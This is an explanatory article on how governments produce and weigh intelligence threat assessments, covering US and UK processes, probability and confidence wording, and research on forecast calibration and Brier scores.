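# How decision-makers weigh conflicting and doubtful threat assessments

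## What a threat assessment is and who uses it

A threat assessment is a written judgement of what an adversary, an event or a technology could do, and how likely that is. Typical questions are whether a state is building nuclear weapons, whether a terrorist group is planning an attack, or whether a foreign government will survive the year. Intelligence analysts write most of these assessments. Presidents, ministers, military commanders and legislators read them, often because they have to decide before anyone can know the answer.

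Companies and governments now also use tests of AI systems as threat assessments, for instance to judge whether a system could break into a computer network. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, had also taken over the White House's AI portfolio.

### From collected report to decision

A threat assessment starts with collected intelligence, such as an agent's report, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. A report from the field comes with a description of its source and notes on how far to trust it. Drawing on a career as a CIA analyst and White House briefer, Curlee (2026) stresses in *What They Want to Hear* that at that stage nobody has weighed the report against everything else the agencies know.

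Analysts weigh the evidence for a threat assessment. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and other senior readers, compares the work to a jigsaw. Analysis means finding the pieces and fitting them together, and assessment means describing the whole picture even though some are missing. Filling the gaps takes judgement, and two competent people can fill them differently.

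The fullest version of the process produces a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal US assessment that states the intelligence agencies' joint view and records their disagreements. Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz of Harvard describe the steps in the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* (2009). A senior civilian or military official, or a leader in Congress, requests an estimate. A National Intelligence Officer, a senior specialist, writes terms of reference that set the questions, the drafting duties and the timetable. Analysts from several agencies write a draft. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which oversees the estimates, criticises the draft, and then agency representatives review it line by line. They attach a confidence level to each main conclusion and discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the intelligence. Finally, the heads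 of all the agencies approve the document, and the NIC sends it to readers in the executive branch and Congress.

This process usually takes several months and can take more than a year. In the autumn of 2002, however, Congress requested an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and the agencies wrote it in less than a month. The slower process also has a drawback. Rosenbach and Peritz warn that a text every agency has to accept can be watered down to the points they all agree on.

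The agencies do not have to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, US law provides for "alternate views" where the NIC considers them appropriate, and these appear in the main text or in footnotes. A declassified CIA paper on the process says that any agency may dissent from all or part of an estimate. The same paper says that policymakers take no part in the analysis or the negotiation between agencies, so that people who want a particular answer do not help to write it.

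An estimate opens with its key judgements, a short list of its main conclusions. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes this list as an executive summary. Many readers read only the list, and Rosenbach and Peritz thought it necessary to urge policymakers to read important estimates to the end.

Decision-makers often receive an assessment from a briefer as well as on paper. In *First Callers*, Treverton (2013) studied how three US administrations used their daily intelligence document and found that senior officials valued the briefers at least as much as the text, because they could ask them questions. These conversations are not always easy. Treverton describes policy officials and analysts as two tribes: the officials have little time, hope to change things and want "the" answer, while the analysts look further ahead and attend to what might go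 wrong. After the briefing, the policymaker makes the decision. In its *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, forbids analysts to shape an assessment in favour of any policy.

A case from 2025 shows how an assessment moves from request to decision. Emily Harding reconstructed it in *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In late January a White House official asked for an assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The legal case for deporting its members under an old wartime law depended on whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. About a month later the NIC delivered a joint memorandum, a shorter product than an NIE, which concluded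 that the government most likely was not. On 15 March the president invoked the law anyway. Later that month the intelligence director's acting chief of staff told the NIC to rethink its assessment, and in April a second memorandum reached broadly the same conclusion.

The FBI dissented in part. Its analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies abroad. They relied on interviews with detained migrants, which most other agencies discounted because the migrants had a motive to say what their questioners wanted to hear. The agencies had the same evidence but disagreed about how much of it to believe. Harding considers such dissents fairly common and requests for a second look quite normal. Pressing analysts for a particular answer, however, is politicization, the bending of intelligence to suit a policy.

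### The main products and bodies

The best-known product is the President's Daily Brief (PDB), a daily summary of intelligence for the president and a few senior officials. US presidents have received some version of it since 1946, according to the intelligence agencies' page *What is the PDB?*. The modern form dates from 1961, when President Kennedy's staff felt overwhelmed by overlapping publications. Treverton recounts that Kennedy's military aide asked for one paper with everything worth the president's attention, small enough to fit in a breast pocket.

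A National Intelligence Estimate takes months to produce, while the President's Daily Brief has to be ready by the next morning. In the mid-1990s, the brief's staff met early on the day before delivery, and the returning briefers told them what that morning's readers had asked about. The staff asked offices for items until late afternoon and had a draft ready for senior review by eight in the evening. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now coordinates and delivers the brief, though Treverton found that the CIA still did most of the work.

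Presidents differ widely in how they receive the President's Daily Brief and who else sees it. George H. W. Bush read it with a CIA officer in the room and let only about six senior officials see it. Under Bill Clinton, as many as two dozen saw it. Beth Sanner, who briefed Donald Trump in his first term, said in The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief* that Trump took oral briefings two or three times a week and did not read the document. A doubt written in the document would not have reached him unless the briefer mentioned it.

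In Britain the central body is the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where senior representatives from across government review and endorse assessments so that ministers receive an agreed one. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually drafts the assessments, and its head also chairs the committee. According to the government's page on the JIC, members must also tell their own ministers about any assessment that seems to call for action. British departments that will act on an assessment can therefore be represented on the committee that settles its wording, whereas the American process excludes policymakers at that stage.

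The American arrangements were under strain in 2026. The director of national intelligence is officially the president's chief intelligence adviser, but Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, effectively fills that role. Officials cited in *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said that the CIA stopped co-writing NIC assessments in 2025, and two people familiar with the matter said that the council's output had slowed. A CIA spokesperson responded that the agency "participates fully" in the process, and an ODNI official said that the number of assessments was close to its historic trend. If the critics are right, leaders will more often have to reconcile the separate views of single agencies themselves. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national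 intelligence, fears that each official will pick the agency that suits them.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and missing evidence

People often use "uncertain" for three situations that call for different responses. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new chemical plant just across its border makes nerve agent.

- **The agencies disagree.** The foreign intelligence service trusts a defector who worked at the plant and puts the chance at 80 percent. Military intelligence distrusts the defector, sees no special safety equipment in its photographs, and puts the chance at 20 percent.
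- **One agency is unsure.** It has plenty of reports, but they point both ways, and its analysts will say only that the chance lies between 30 and 70 percent.
- **The evidence is too thin.** All anyone has is an old photograph of the roof. The analysts decline to give a figure, because they would be making it up.

A minister who hears the two agencies disagree should ask about the defector, since their disagreement depends on whether that person is telling the truth. The unsure agency's wide range is its finding, so there is no disagreement to settle, and the minister can prepare for both possibilities or pay for more intelligence collection. If the government has only the photograph, it must either find out more or decide on other grounds. A hurried summary can turn all three cases into "about fifty-fifty", because that is the average of 80 and 20, the middle of the range from 30 to 70,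 and what people tend to say when they have no idea.

Four terms help distinguish these situations. *Probability* is how likely a statement is to be true. Analysts give it as a percentage or in words such as "likely", for which the US agencies have an official scale. *Analytic confidence* is how well founded that probability is, usually graded low, moderate or high. Analysts can have high or low confidence in the same probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an analyst should be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, because a closer look at the coin would hardly change the figure. If a 50 percent estimate for the chemical plant rests on a rumour, the analyst should have low confidence in it, because one good report could change it a lot.

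A *caveat* is a stated limit on a finding, such as a doubtful source or an untested assumption. An example is "the defector left the plant before production began". The intelligence reform law that Congress passed in 2004 calls for reviews of whether analysts "properly caveat" their judgements, according to the National Intelligence University. A *dissent* is a recorded judgement that differs from the majority view. If a joint assessment adopted the 80 percent figure, military intelligence could record its 20 percent as a dissent.

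### Bad judgement and bad luck

"Estimates are not predictions of the future," wrote a participant in the process whom the Congressional Research Service (2006) quotes; they are considered judgements about the likely course of events. Readers forget this easily once they know how things turned out. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in the spring of 2012 who gives the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60 percent chance of staying in power through the year and a 40 percent chance of falling. Had he fallen, many people would have called her wrong. But events with a 40 percent chance happen four times in ten, and her figure allowed for exactly that. (He stayed, which does not prove her right either.)

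Scoring analysts by hits and misses also gives them a reason to hide their doubts. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Assad will stay, and she earns one point for naming the right outcome. If she predicts that he will stay, she can expect 0.6 points. Suppose she may also split her forecast and earn the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. If she reports 60 and 40 percent, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points, so she does better by claiming a certainty she does not have. Other measures, such as the Brier score, remove this incentive.

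A long record helps to show whether an agency's judgements are good. Of a hundred statements that it calls 60 percent likely, roughly sixty should come true. For a single judgement, the better test is how the analysts reached it with what they had at the time. The 2002 estimate on Iraq failed that test. A Senate inquiry, which the Belfer Center memo summarises, found that analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and had in places built new judgements on old ones without carrying the old doubts forward. Those would have been faults even if the weapons had been found. An agency can also be right by luck, for example if it calls the chemical plant a weapons factory because of a rumour that happens to be true.

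A decision-maker can also accept an assessment and still act against its most likely answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser stress that both the probability of an event and the harm it would do matter. If analysts see a 20 percent chance that the plant makes nerve agent, their best guess is that it is harmless. A minister may still sensibly buy gas masks for the nearest town, because masks are cheap and an attack on unprotected people would be a catastrophe. If the chance is 80 percent, the minister may still refuse to bomb the plant, because bombing could release the nerve agent or start a war.

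Such a choice depends on much that the assessment doesn't cover. NIEs deal with foreign developments and do not weigh American strength and plans against those of the other side, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so readers have to make that comparison themselves. Leaders may also know things that the analysts do not, for instance from their own talks with a foreign head of state. Overruling the analysts on such grounds can be reasonable, particularly if the leader tells them the reason and they can check it. It is much harder to defend if the leader's only objection is that the conclusion is unwelcome.

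## How doubt is put into words and numbers

Analysts have to tell readers how sure to be of a judgement. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged in a national estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the odds to be much lower.

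Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that this was perhaps more worrying than the State Department's misreading. The board had been producing estimates for five months, and its members might have been agreeing on wording without agreeing on its meaning.

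### Kent's chart and its critics

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up rules. If analysts could say only that an event was neither certain nor impossible, they should call it "possible", with no modifier. If they could judge the odds, they should choose one of five terms. "Almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, with margins that ranged from 5 to 12 points either way depending on the term. Kent and Foster had first tried eleven terms, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them.

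Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets" and those on his own side "mathematicians". The poets argued that phrases such as "may well" convey a useful shade of meaning when the evidence cannot support "probably". They also pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will not notice how carefully a mathematician has chosen each word. Kent admitted this and deplored it. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his associates.

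In a survey published in the same issue of the CIA's journal, David Wark asked analysts and policy officials what odds they attached to common expressions of likelihood. About 80 percent of each group agreed to within ten percentage points on "highly likely", but only 49 percent of the analysts and 55 percent of the policy officials did on "serious possibility".

Even if everyone had agreed on what the terms meant, a correct term could still have sounded too reassuring. For a 30 percent chance that an enemy is about to attack, the chart's term is "probably not". Kent thought that in such cases the writer should add a few words to make the danger plain.

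### The official scales

US intelligence agencies now share a scale for expressing likelihood in words and percentages. ODNI set it out in 2015 in Intelligence Community Directive 203, its rules for analysis. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, gives Britain's scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US range | US terms | UK range (approximate) | UK term |
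|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | above 0 to 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 40% to just under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | 80–90% | highly likely |
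| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | 95% to just under 100% | almost certain |

The British ranges have gaps between them, presumably so that analysts don't have to argue over whether a chance is 77 or 78 percent. They also leave no word for an exactly even chance. The British and American scales differ most just below 50 percent. An American analyst who puts the chance of invasion at 40 percent has to call it "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The American term has the fault that Kent noticed, since few people would expect "unlikely" to cover a 40 percent chance.

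A scale helps only if analysts use its words. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined 50 expressions in key judgements from the 1950s to the 2000s, before the 2015 scale was introduced. The most common by far was "will", which appeared over 700 times and expresses no doubt. According to PHIA, British standards now require analysts to define any wording they use from outside their scale.

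Readers also have to understand the terms as the scale defines them. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested this with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw a chart that linked twelve people to an insurgent group, with a term such as "likely" on each link to show how probable the connection was, and they converted each term into a percentage. Their typical readings of "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely" were close to the official British values. But their median reading of "remote chance" was 30 percent, although the term should mean 5 percent at most. They read "highly unlikely" as 10 percent, which made it less probable than a "remote chance". On average, the highest and lowest readings of a term were 64 percentage points apart.

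The participants read "realistic possibility" as 60 percent, although on the British scale it means less than an even chance. The phrase breaks Kent's rule against putting an adjective before "possibility". Six decades earlier, Wark's analysts had also most often read "serious possibility" as 60 percent.

English was not the participants' first language, which may explain some of the trouble with "remote". But NATO allies share assessments in English, so non-native readers matter. Language also does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the earlier studies that Dhami and colleagues review, mostly of native speakers, found that readings varied widely too. In those studies, official number ranges did little to reduce the variation, since people find it hard to give up their own meanings. Analysts also resorted to guesswork when they had to combine several verbal probabilities. Dhami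 and colleagues replaced the words with lines of different darkness or thickness, and the readings varied about as much.

### Confidence levels

The scales cover only how likely something is. Analysts also state their confidence in that probability, and this label has caused even more confusion. A box printed in US national estimates since 2005, reproduced in *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), defines three grades. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but lacks enough corroboration. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious worries about a source.

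Researchers at the National Intelligence University traced the history of confidence levels in a paper that ODNI released in 2024, using information only up to April 2019. In the 1950s "confidence" referred to the margin of error around figures such as Soviet production. In 1984 a committee drew up a "confidence level table", but it matched words to probabilities. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. After Congress called for better caveats in 2004, a 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define the term.

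The agencies therefore developed their own definitions. Most adopted high, moderate and low, but they never agreed on the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Most assessments appeared to receive "moderate" by default, so readers could learn very little from the grade.

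Senior readers were also unsure what an assessment meant when it put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, as in "we have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia". A reader could easily take "moderate confidence" as a second probability that weakens the first. Kent had noticed a similar problem with "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, the phrase works out at 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which is not what the writer intends.

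In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a senior ODNI official, told the staff of the National Intelligence Council and the President's Daily Brief to state likelihood and confidence separately, and Directive 203 has required separate sentences since 2015. The approved form is "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because…" University researchers found that the confusion between the two continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018. The researchers offered four options without choosing one: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept of confidence, replace it or do nothing.

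British analysts use a common tool to rate the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. PHIA also wants them to explain what causes the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. The rating is still a single word, though analysts can be unsure for quite different reasons.

### Three parts of confidence

The university's researchers called it nonsensical to say that something is almost certain and then express low confidence. Yet CIA director Michael Hayden did almost exactly that in 2007, when he briefed President George W. Bush about a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but the CIA could not find the other parts, such as a plant to extract the bomb material. He could therefore offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush replied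 that his policy required an imminent threat and decided not to strike.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use this case to argue that analysts should divide confidence into three parts. One is *reliability of available evidence*, meaning how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. For example, a doctor may tell a patient that a disease is very unlikely because it is rare, or because many tests found no sign of it. The probability may be the same, but only the tests give evidence about this patient. In standard decision theory this difference should not affect the choice, because a 60 percent chance counts the same however the analyst arrived at it. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the difference matters for ethical and political reasons, since many people object to a government that does harm without concrete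 proof.

*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far sensible people could differ about the right probability. When President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. (Directive 203 separately tells analysts to report significant differences of judgement.)

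*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate is likely to change if the decision-maker waits. In the autumn of 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave. At al-Kibar, by contrast, the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so the United States could keep watching with little risk.

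An analyst can in principle put a number on each part of her confidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the chemical plant across the border makes nerve agent. If she accepts that the same evidence could support any figure from 30 to 70 percent, the range of reasonable opinion is wide. If she would have reached a very different view without her assumptions about the neighbouring government, the evidence is not very reliable. And if an inspector is about to visit, she may expect her figure to be either 5 or 95 percent by next month, which makes it highly responsive to new information. A minister who hears only "50 percent, low confidence" cannot tell whether to wait for the inspector.

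Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials would use such details. They gave 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College three imaginary decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage case, the chance that the captives were in the compound was either 60 or 75 percent. Participants also learned whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further work could change their view. The researchers varied each detail at random.

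All three parts affected how participants judged the proposals. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each changed support for action, while the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness mattered most to whether people wanted to wait. When further work could change the estimate, support for delay was above 5 on a seven-point scale whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further work would change little, support was 4.3 if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they did not. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but it is unclear why disagreement would increase support for delay among participants who had just read that more investigation was unlikely to help.

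In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online answered questions such as how likely Hillary Clinton was to win the 2016 election, and rated each answer on five-point scales for the three parts of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For the Clinton question, people tended to report plenty of reliable evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but more room than usual for reasonable disagreement.

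So untrained people can tell the three parts of a confidence label apart, and officials respond to them. Neither experiment shows that the ratings are accurate or that they lead to better decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three parts together. Rating the parts separately might at least make it harder to dismiss a finding just because it is labelled "low confidence", as critics did with a report on Iran in June 2025.

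### Numbers instead of words

Intelligence agencies have mostly avoided percentages, even though a percentage would leave no doubt about what "likely" means. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look too precise. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Some analysts also find it unnatural to express judgements about politics as numbers.

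Fear of blame is another reason analysts prefer words to numbers. If an analyst writes that a coup is "a serious possibility", she can later explain the phrase to fit whatever happened. If she writes 70 percent and there is no coup, critics can quote the number against her. Supporters of numbers see this as an advantage, because an agency can learn from its record only if its claims are clear enough to score. A 2011 report by the US National Research Council recommended numerical probabilities partly for that reason, and also recommended that analysts state the uncertainty around them. A range such as "between 30 and 50 percent" is clear without being especially precise.

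The DIA once tried putting percentages in its assessments, an approach it later rejected. Its leaders wondered why their analysts could not give percentages if weather forecasters could. In January 1976 the agency began adding them to some assessments, along with the letters A, B and C for confidence in the sources. It then surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but not the letters. The low response makes this weak evidence, since the readers who cared most were probably the most likely to reply. The DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its main products.

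The agency's use of percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably two years longer. Marchio thinks it faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Some analysts also lacked training, and the agency did not consistently check how accurate the percentages were. Others warned that readers would mistake a hunch for a measurement.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested that last warning in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) by giving people imaginary decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Half the participants read that an outcome was "likely" or "very likely", and the rest read that its probability was 65 or 80 percent. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, the participants who read them should have been readier to act and less interested in further information.

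Numbers did not make any of the groups more willing to act. Among 1,458 online participants, they lowered support for action by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In a group of 199 officers and officials who saw only the hostage case, support for action fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The main group of 208 officers and officials showed no significant change in support for action.

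It is less clear that numbers made people think harder about risk, because the two versions may not have described equally good odds. The numerical version gave the rescuers an 80 percent chance of bringing the hostages out alive if the hostages were there, while the verbal version used the words "very likely". On the official US scale, "very likely" runs from 80 to 95 percent, so some people who saw the words probably imagined a safer mission. That could explain part of the extra caution among people who saw the number.

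People did score worse on accuracy when they had to give numbers. The same main group and 1,561 online participants judged the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others on a seven-step verbal scale. Friedman and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale and compared their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. Those who used numbers scored 14 percent worse among the officers and officials and 11 percent worse online. The gap shrank to between 4 and 8 percent when the researchers allowed for people using words such as "remote" more narrowly than the scale's designers intended.

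The main problem was overconfidence. Officers and officials who used numbers gave answers that averaged 26 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 for those who used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the resulting loss of accuracy, and in the better half of each group the two methods did about equally well. Friedman and colleagues therefore lean towards numbers, provided that analysts get training, since other research has found that even an hour of it can reduce overconfidence. The experiment is less informative about the effect of blame, because nobody's career depended on the answers. Analysts who expect a hearing after every mistake might instead give estimates closer to 50 percent.

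### A shorter scale

A former analyst recently proposed cutting the official scale of probability words from seven steps to four. The proposal appeared in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, written while Tulsi Gabbard was director of national intelligence and cutting that office's staff. The former analyst had written and edited thousands of assessments and says that only a tiny percentage used the official scale. Analysts mostly write "likely" or "unlikely", and much of their best work reaches readers by email or telephone, where nobody consults a table. The article also describes debates over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when the reader would have accepted either.

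The article overstates how fine the present scale is. It criticises five-point increments, but only the first and last steps are that narrow, and the others cover 10 to 25 points. It uses "possible" for a chance of 30 to 50 percent, although this is one of the words Wark's readers could not agree on. Fewer steps would also lose information about serious but improbable threats. The article implies that everything below 30 percent would share one step. A government might reasonably ignore a 2 percent chance of a nerve-agent attack and prepare for a 25 percent chance, but the assessment would describe both the same way.

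## How accurate the judgements are

A clearly stated probability can still be wrong. Researchers test for this by comparing many stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. They have done this with officials' survey answers, volunteers' forecasts and finished intelligence reports, and the results conflict. Officials who answer quickly express far too much certainty, while analysts in one Canadian intelligence unit expressed too little for years.

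### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities assigned to statements match the share of those statements that prove true. An analyst who gives each of a hundred statements a 70 percent chance of being true is overconfident if only 55 are true and underconfident if 90 are.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. An analyst can also discriminate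 well and be badly calibrated. If she gives 95 percent to every true statement and 85 percent to every false one, she has separated them perfectly, but a reader who takes the 85 percent literally will think the false statements are probably true.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. Let f be the probability that an analyst gives to a statement, written as a fraction, and let o be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For N statements:

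Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose an official assigns a 90 percent probability to each of a hundred statements, and 58 of them are true. Each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The official's score is the average, 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.81, or about 0.346. If the official had said 58 percent each time, the score would have been 0.244. The difference comes entirely from poor calibration and equals (0.90 − 0.58)². A colleague who claimed no knowledge and said 50 percent each time would have scored 0.25, much better than the overconfident official.

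For a varied set of statements, the score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Researchers first group the statements by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of that group that is true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of true statements, b. Outcome variance is b × (1 − b), the score a person would get by giving b to every statement, and it depends only on the questions. If one statement in ten is true, a person who says 10 percent every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the particular cases. An agency could get a similar score by predicting every year that stable countries will have no coups, so raw scores on different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

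### Quick answers from officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of officials. The 1,894 officials took it between 2015 and 2023 at four defence colleges and schools in Canada, Europe and the United States. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

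When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 58 percent of the time. For the 50,408 judgements that officials gave as numbers, the figure was 57 percent. Officials who answered 0 or 100 percent were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time, so using words did not remove the overconfidence. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident. The forecasts were worse than the factual answers, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

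The average Brier score was 0.280 among the 1,470 officials whose individual scores Friedman reports, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Sixteen percent could have expected a better score from picking percentages at random. The officials had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. If they had ranked the statements in the same order but made every answer less certain, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

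Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman tested this with pairs of opposite statements. Half the participants might estimate the chance that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent for 244 of the questions. People may find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or they may just tend to agree with a questioner.

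Either habit can distort an intelligence assessment before anyone has looked at the evidence. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, as some of the evidence available at the time suggested. Friedman suggests that analysts should estimate the chances of centrifuges, rockets and other uses together, instead of asking only whether the tubes were for centrifuges. For the same reason, a minister would do better to ask what the chemical plant across the border makes than whether it makes nerve agent.

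A short warning improved officials' accuracy. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less extreme answers. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had no warning (lower is better), and 91 percent of the gain came from greater caution. The officials who read the warning still scored worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. They answered the questions straight after reading it, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a week.

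The officials gave quick answers rather than finished assessments, working without files or colleagues and facing no penalty for mistakes. Friedman therefore treats the results as a measure of intuition, which still matters because leaders often have to rely on it. Professional experience does not seem to have made the officials less overconfident. When 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one class at the US National War College, they were about as overconfident as the officials.

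### Scoring finished assessments

Finished reports are harder to score, because analysts seldom write numbers and many forecasts are too vague to check. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found unusually good records in Canada. From 2005 to 2011, a team covering the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic assessment unit gave each clear forecast a numerical probability in its internal drafts, though the finished reports expressed the likelihood only in words. A typical forecast gave one chance in ten that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the team later judged whether the forecast events had happened.

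That left 1,514 usable forecasts, of which 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074, which is the outcome variance of 0.240, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus only 0.016 for calibration error. Discrimination accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

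There was some calibration error, mainly from underconfidence. To correct it, Mandel and Barnes would change a stated 75 percent to 90 and a stated 90 to 100. They consider underconfidence less bad than overconfidence because it means that analysts know more than they claim. But a minister who hears 75 percent may still put off something that 90 percent would have justified.

Vague forecasts were left out of the good score, but including some of them made little difference. Analysts had put no number on about 16 percent of the forecasts, because words such as "could" or "might" were too imprecise, and a fifth of the numbered ones had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes counted "could" and "might" as 50 percent, the average score rose only to 0.097. They later extended the study in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018) with 2,013 scorable forecasts expressed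 in words, which they converted to numbers. Those forecasts were also accurate and underconfident.

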